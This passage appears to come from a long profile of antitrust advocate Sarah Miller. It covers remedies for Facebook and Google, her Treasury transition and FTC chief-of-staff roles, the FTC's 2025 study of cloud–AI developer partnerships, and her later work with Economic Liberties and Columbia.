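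If a remedy makes some people leave, Facebook becomes less useful to their friends, some of whom leave too. The model repeats this calculation until the numbers settle. Benzell and Chang estimated that Facebook's value before any remedy was about $14 billion a month, of which 87 percent went to users.

They first split Facebook into two networks whose users could not contact each other, and assumed that nobody would join both. The two companies competed by showing fewer advertisements, and advertising revenue fell by 49.5 percent. But 21.8 percent of users left. Those who remained were divided between two networks, so the average user kept only

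0.5 × (1 − 0.218) = 0.391

or 39 percent, of their former connections. Users' surplus fell by a third.

This is a strong argument against cutting a social network in half, but Miller and her co-authors had instead proposed separating Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp. For this case the model gives a much smaller loss of 5.3 percent, and that figure depends heavily on Benzell and Chang's assumption that the separation would make 5 percent of Americans lose interest in Facebook. They also left out the main expected benefit, from an independent Instagram or WhatsApp, because they considered it speculative, so the model would naturally find a loss.

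Interoperability did better. If enough competitors entered and their users could all reach one another, participation would rise by 5.2 percent and users' surplus by 6.6 percent, or about $806 million a month. Facebook's advertising profits would disappear, but total welfare would still rise by 4.8 percent. This result supports the part of the 2020 plan that would have connected the networks, though it assumes that rivals would enter. Users gained the most, 17.8 percent, in a scenario where they bargained collectively and Facebook paid them all its advertising revenue.

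The model leaves out disinformation, addiction and loss of privacy, the harms that most concerned Miller. Benzell and Chang acknowledge that if those harms are large, remedies that shrink Facebook, including a break-up, become more attractive. Their results therefore show that network effects are valuable and easy to destroy, but can't establish whether Miller's plan would have done more good than harm. The results also have little bearing on Google, since people don't use a search engine mainly to reach their friends.

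### What the courts ordered Google to do

Federal judges have since found Google to be an illegal monopolist in two cases, one about search and the other about advertising technology, but neither judge ordered the company to be broken up.

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant and Gemini app. He also ordered it to share certain index and user data with rivals and to supply them with search results and ads, according to the Department of Justice. He rejected a forced sale of Chrome, compulsory menus of search engines, and a complete ban on payments for distribution, as the Department acknowledged in a later filing. The restrictions last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

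The advertising case concerned the tools that websites use to sell ad space. Google owns both a leading exchange, where advertisers bid for the space, and the software publishers use to manage it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in 2025 that Google unlawfully tied the two together. The government asked her to make Google sell both, according to Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026). On 2 September 2026 she ordered changes to Google's conduct instead, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). She also declined to make Google publish the code that runs its auctions, according to Rijo's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

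| Plan of April 2020 | Search ruling, 2025 | Advertising ruling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the web index in a separate company that licenses it | Google keeps the index but must share some of its data | Not at issue |
| Make Chrome independent | Rejected | Not at issue |
| Make the advertising business independent | Not ordered | Sale of the exchange and publisher software rejected |
| Ban payments for default placement | Exclusive contracts banned, but no complete ban on payments | Not at issue |
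| Make Maps, Android and YouTube independent | Not ordered | Not ordered |

The search ruling gives rivals part of what Miller wanted from a separate index company, but Google still owns the index and competes with the firms that depend on it. Overall, the judges came much closer to Hovenkamp's approach than to hers. Other authorities have taken her side on advertising. According to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026), the European Commission said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

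The search case isn't over. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause (Bloomberg, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February (Bloomberg, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In July, the department and the states asked the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026).

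Miller and her co-authors predicted in 2020 that conservative courts might weaken aggressive remedies. Courts did weaken them, but probably not because the judges were conservative. Bill Clinton appointed Brinkema and Barack Obama appointed Mehta, so the reluctance to break up companies extends well beyond conservative judges.

### Congress and the Biden administration

Legislation was another route to a break-up in the 2020 plan, and Economic Liberties campaigned for it. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills. One would have forced the largest platforms to give up businesses that created conflicts of interest, and another would have required interoperability. When that Congress ended in January 2023, it had passed none of the bills that mattered most to the plan and only two of the narrower ones. One raised the fees companies pay the government to review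 their largest mergers, and the other made it easier for states to keep antitrust cases in the courts they chose.

Economic Liberties had more success influencing the debate over who should enforce the existing laws. In January 2021 it published *The Courage to Learn*, a critical review of antitrust policy under Obama with recommendations for the incoming Biden administration. The same month, Miller and Stoller argued in the Guardian that Donald Trump's removal from social media was a distraction from the platforms' power and advertising business.

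When Biden chose Khan for the FTC that March, Miller called her "a once-in-a-generation legal mind" in a statement from the American Economic Liberties Project. She also called her the "intellectual architect" of the government's cases against Facebook and Google. The second description was generous to Khan, a former colleague. Khan had helped develop the ideas behind the Facebook case, but officials in the Trump administration had brought both federal cases. Miller urged Biden to appoint another opponent of monopoly to the commission, and to fill the Justice Department's antitrust division with aggressive state enforcers and lawyers experienced in suing companies.

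## Government work, Columbia and artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

### The Treasury review team

In November 2020, Biden's transition named Miller to the team reviewing the Treasury, where she had worked for two years after the financial crisis and had been dissatisfied. She later publicly urged Biden to appoint aggressive enforcers.

An agency review team studies a department for an incoming president, works with the outgoing officials on the handover, and recommends changes in policy. It has no authority over the department. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, wrote of the teams' recommendations that the new cabinet secretary and the president "can take them or leave them". He thought the lists of team members were a better guide to hiring than to policy, because people on them might well join the administration. Miller joined it more than two years later, at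 the FTC.

The Treasury team had 27 members, according to Talking Points Memo's *Biden-Harris Transition Names Agency Review Teams*. Its leader, Don Graves, had been a counsellor to Biden and then worked at KeyBank in Cleveland. He was paid from the transition's fund, and the other 26, including Miller, were volunteers. They included Simon Johnson, an economist who advocated bank reform; Mehrsa Baradaran, an expert on racial equity in banking; and Damon Silvers of the AFL-CIO labour federation. Dayen thought the team unusual because it had far more progressives on finance than he would have expected from any transition in the previous fifty years, and fewer veterans of the Obama administration. Miller was both a progressive on finance and an Obama administration veteran.

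The list also included people from the Mortgage Bankers Association, LinkedIn, large corporate law firms and Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. Seven months earlier, Miller had proposed splitting Google into eleven companies. Dayen saw the group as a "team of rivals" and worried much more about the team for the White House budget office, which had people from Lyft, Airbnb and Amazon's cloud business. The budget office contains a small unit that reviews regulations from across the government, and Matt Stoller, Miller's colleague at Economic Liberties, told Dayen that big business was trying to take it over.

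The transition's disclosures about its team members don't show what Miller recommended. They cover each member's latest employer and source of funding, which the law required the transition to disclose, according to its own description in CAPPS's *Agency Review Teams*. Volunteers served in a personal capacity, so the proposals that Economic Liberties published for Biden in January 2021 can't be treated as hers. Those proposals also concerned antitrust enforcement, which is not the Treasury's job. Her 2020 essay is a slightly better guide, because in it she wanted tax policy and financial regulation to work against monopoly, and the Treasury deals with both. She may have made the same case to Graves's team, but that is a guess.

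### Adviser and chief of staff at the FTC

On 6 March 2023 the American Economic Liberties Project announced in *Economic Liberties Executive Director to Depart for Role at FTC* (2023) that Miller would become special advisor to Khan. Later biographies give her title as senior advisor and add a second post, chief of staff.

The date of Miller's second post, as chief of staff, is less certain. Elizabeth Wilkins joined the agency in that role in February 2022, according to Legal Newsline's *As court losses mount, Khan remakes FTC with like-minded hires*. GPO (2024), the federal publishing office, lists Miller as chief of staff in the *Plum Book*, its directory of senior federal posts. Miller's own calendar for December 2023, which the FTC released, includes a "Check-in with Chief of Staff" arranged by Khan, so she probably held the job by then.

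That calendar and another that the FTC released for May 2024 give some idea of Miller's work. Most days began with a morning meeting. She had regular check-ins with the bureaus responsible for competition, consumer protection and economics, and with the offices that handle technology, legal advice, Congress and the press. Her calendars also listed Khan's meetings with Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jon Tester, with the president of a food workers' union, and with Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner whom Khan saw weekly. Other entries included an interview with a job candidate, staff reviews, timesheets and preparation for a hearing. Miller's job seems to have been a manager's, keeping Khan in touch with a large staff. The calendars don't show what anyone decided in the meetings.

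Khan told her staff in January 2025 that she would leave within weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Lina Khan to Step Down as FTC Chair in the Coming Weeks* (2025). Miller had left by 18 February.

### Objections to hiring an advocate

Conservatives objected as soon as Miller was hired. In March 2023 the Washington Free Beacon's *FTC Hires Anti-Musk Activist Amid Agency’s Investigation of Twitter* connected her appointment with the agency's inquiry into Twitter. The FTC was examining whether the company, after Elon Musk had laid off many of its employees, still protected users' data as an earlier settlement required. House Republicans called the inquiry harassment and counted more than 350 requests to Twitter in the three months after Musk bought it.

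Miller had criticised the purchase the previous October. She called Musk's potential dependence on the Chinese government concerning, and wanted the Federal Communications Commission and the committee that reviews foreign investment to investigate. But she also said the deal did "not raise antitrust concerns" for the FTC, which makes her an odd choice if Khan wanted someone to pursue Musk. There is still an appearance of bias, because Miller had publicly asked for federal investigations of a man whose company her new employer was investigating.

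An FTC spokesperson told the Washington Free Beacon that Miller's hiring had nothing to do with Twitter and that she would take "no part whatsoever" in the Twitter investigation "or any other investigation the FTC conducts". The spokesperson added that nobody should be surprised when a Biden appointee hires a former Obama official who shares her views on antitrust.

The promise was very broad, and the calendars raise a question about how the agency understood it. Officials withheld parts of some entries under exemption 7(A) of the freedom of information law, which covers law-enforcement records whose release could interfere with a case. They included an update for Khan in November 2023 and a closed meeting of the commissioners in May 2024. An entry doesn't prove that Miller attended, and she could hear an update without conducting an investigation. Still, a chief of staff could hardly do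 the job without knowing something about the agency's cases, so the promise probably meant that she would not work on investigations herself.

The critics would have had a better argument if they had cited Facebook. The FTC was already suing its parent company, Meta, when Miller arrived, and she had spent years campaigning for the break-up that the lawsuit sought. The Free Beacon didn't mention this. A promise about investigations also doesn't obviously cover a lawsuit.

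In July 2023 Legal Newsline made a more general complaint, naming Miller among the like-minded people Khan had hired while 71 staff attorneys left. Robert Bork Jr., whose father was a chief architect of the consumer welfare standard, said Khan was replacing nonpartisan experts with people from "far-left NGOs and progressive centers of power". Legal Newsline conceded that every administration appoints people who agree with it, but argued that agencies with enforcement powers have traditionally treated staff jobs as nonpolitical. That worry is reasonable for the lawyers who bring cases but applies poorly to Miller, because the *Plum Book* lists the chief of staff as a noncareer appointment, the kind a new chair fills with someone she trusts.

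### The study of AI partnerships

Khan's FTC did its most detailed work on competition in artificial intelligence (AI) while Miller was there. On 25 January 2024, the FTC used its Section 6(b) power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. All three commissioners then in office, all Democrats, voted for the study.

Anthropic and OpenAI develop generative AI, the software behind chatbots and image generators. They need very large numbers of specialised chips, called GPUs, to train and run their models, and they rent much of this computing capacity from cloud providers, which run data centres. The three largest providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google (owned by Alphabet), had also invested in the developers, and all three build AI products of their own.

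FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. Using public reports, they put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion, a total of $24.3 billion. In return, the investors received large equity stakes and some revenue-sharing rights. To varying degrees, they also gained rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, or to receive exclusive or preferential treatment.

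The partnerships also required the developers to spend a large part of the money on the investor's own cloud services. The staff called this circular spending. Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a developer, which agrees to buy $700 million of computing from it, and that computing costs the provider $400 million to supply. The provider's real outlay is then

$1 billion − $700 million + $400 million = $700 million

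An investor with no cloud business would have to pay the full $1 billion for the same stake. The figures are invented, but they show why the staff thought the arrangement could reduce a cloud provider's potential losses.

The staff identified three things to watch. First, a cloud provider might limit the computing power available to developers other than its partner. Chips were already scarce, and an employee of one provider complained in an internal document that steep discounts for a few large customers were encouraging those customers to hoard. The partnerships might also concentrate engineering talent in a few companies.

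Second, the developers might find it hard to switch providers. Their contracts committed them to spending billions of dollars, and some restricted their dealings with other providers. Switching also takes time, partly because software written for one kind of chip may not work on another.

Third, the investors could learn things that their competitors could not. In the FTC's summary, one cloud provider described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Another document from a cloud provider described partnership as a quicker way to learn how to refine such models than waiting for its own to mature. A company that sells computing to a developer, owns part of it and competes with it has an obvious use for that information. This seems the most worrying of the three findings because the companies' own documents show that they valued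 the access, though not that anyone misused it.

The staff covered only three partnerships, relied on documents submitted up to September 2024, and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

### Khan's argument about bottlenecks

Khan announced the study at an FTC conference on AI, where the Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman explained why people who worry about monopoly focus on chips and data centres. An application such as ChatGPT needs a model, the model needs cloud computing, and the cloud needs chips. He said that each step down is more concentrated. Several companies offered models, but three dominated cloud computing, and one was predominant in designing the most advanced chips, according to the FTC transcript (2024).

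According to the FTC's written version of her remarks, Khan said that firms controlling an essential input can exploit everyone who depends on it. She wanted to know whether companies controlling cloud infrastructure and access to GPUs could "impose coercive terms, charge extractive fees, or deepen their existing moats". Miller had quoted Warren Buffett on his liking for businesses with moats for much the same purpose in her 2020 essay.

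Khan relied heavily on history. Officials had treated Boeing as a national champion before it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and she blamed the resulting concentration for Boeing's later quality problems. She also argued that the internet companies of the 2000s had stayed dominant by buying or shutting out rivals. She concluded that policy would decide whether AI opened markets or left a few firms in control.

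These examples show that protecting a dominant company can go badly, but not that cloud providers will exploit AI developers. Three large providers competing for the same customers may behave differently from a monopolist, and Anthropic had both Amazon and Google as partners. A developer that signs an exclusive contract, or adapts its software to one provider's chips, loses some of the benefit of that competition. The study's evidence on contracts and switching therefore matters more to Khan's case than the Boeing example does.

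### Two partial dissents

By January 2025 the commission had two Republican members. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the study because the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked, but he objected to the section on things to watch, which he called speculation. He argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and he advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

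Ferguson also feared that hasty regulation could strangle AI or drive its development to hostile countries. He thought AI might be the most serious challenge the big technology companies had faced since becoming dominant. If so, heavy-handed regulation could protect them. But he also wanted the FTC to prevent those companies from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers, a concern close to Khan's.

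In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) joined his objection. She valued the detail about individual partnerships and suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such companies could restrict free speech.

Ferguson was right that the study could not predict how the partnerships would affect competition, as the staff had admitted. But the staff were right to include their questions, because a list of contract terms is of little use to policymakers who aren't told why exclusivity or access to a competitor's plans might matter. The two sides disagreed more about how much an agency should publish before it can prove harm than about the facts. Ferguson became chairman later that month, so he would decide on any follow-up.

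### Miller's part in the AI work

The study is the FTC's work, and the speech is Khan's. The FTC thanked six people by name for their work on the study, including chief technologist Stephanie Nguyen and Mark Suter. Miller was not among them, though the FTC made clear that the list was incomplete.

Miller saw both of them often. Her calendars show a short meeting with Nguyen on most Tuesdays and, in May 2024, weekly check-ins with Suter. The legible entries don't mention the AI study, but the FTC blacked out many subjects, so the calendars don't show whether the three discussed it.

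The study also resembles the Section 6(b) studies of Facebook and Google that Miller and her allies had called for in 2018 and 2020. But the FTC has used this power for decades, and Khan didn't need Miller to suggest it. Miller's decision to work for Khan is good evidence that she supported Khan's general approach, but it doesn't show what she thinks about any particular AI company or rule.

### The Economic Liberties board and Columbia

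Miller joined the board of the American Economic Liberties Project in February 2025 (*Economic Liberties Welcomes Founder Sarah Miller*, 2025). She praised her former colleagues for achieving more than their size would suggest in "the fight between American democracy and monopoly power". Nidhi Hegde, the executive director, credited Miller with helping to reinvigorate the FTC's enforcement, but gave no examples.

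Several other people from Khan's FTC went to Economic Liberties. The group lists the former commissioner Alvaro Bedoya and the former policy director Hannah Garden-Monheit as senior fellows. Shaoul Sussman, who helped run the FTC's competition litigation, is on the board with Miller.

In spring 2026 Columbia Law School launched the Center for Law and the Economy, with Khan and fellow law professor Lev Menand as directors. Menand had served on Biden's review team for the Federal Reserve and financial regulators in 2020. The center supports research on the laws that govern economic activity, from antitrust to banking and consumer protection, and trains students from around the country for careers in scholarship and public service.

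Menand said the United States had too little expertise in economic law, and cited the 2008 financial crisis as an example of the harm this can do. Miller had drawn a different lesson from the crisis, objecting to the values of the people in charge at the Treasury, which more training would not necessarily change.

The twelve people Columbia named at the launch included Khan, who had chaired the FTC, and five people who had worked there under her. Miller, Garden-Monheit and Sussman belong to both the center and Economic Liberties. This overlap makes it easier to turn research into campaigns, but it also means that either organisation's support for the other's ideas is not very independent.

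The center and Economic Liberties also have a donor in common. Columbia thanked the Omidyar Network, whose founder, Pierre Omidyar, had helped fund Economic Liberties. The center's other supporters are the Ford, Marguerite Casey, Hewlett and Nathan Cummings foundations, and a fellowship fund for former federal employees that the Knight Foundation supports.

Some research at the Center for Law and the Economy concerns AI. Nguyen is working on how governments can investigate AI and surveillance, including their use in setting prices. Doha Mekki, formerly of the Justice Department, is studying algorithmic collusion, in which competitors' pricing software keeps prices high, perhaps without the companies speaking to one another. The center describes Miller as supporting all of its strategy and operations, and lists no research subject for her.
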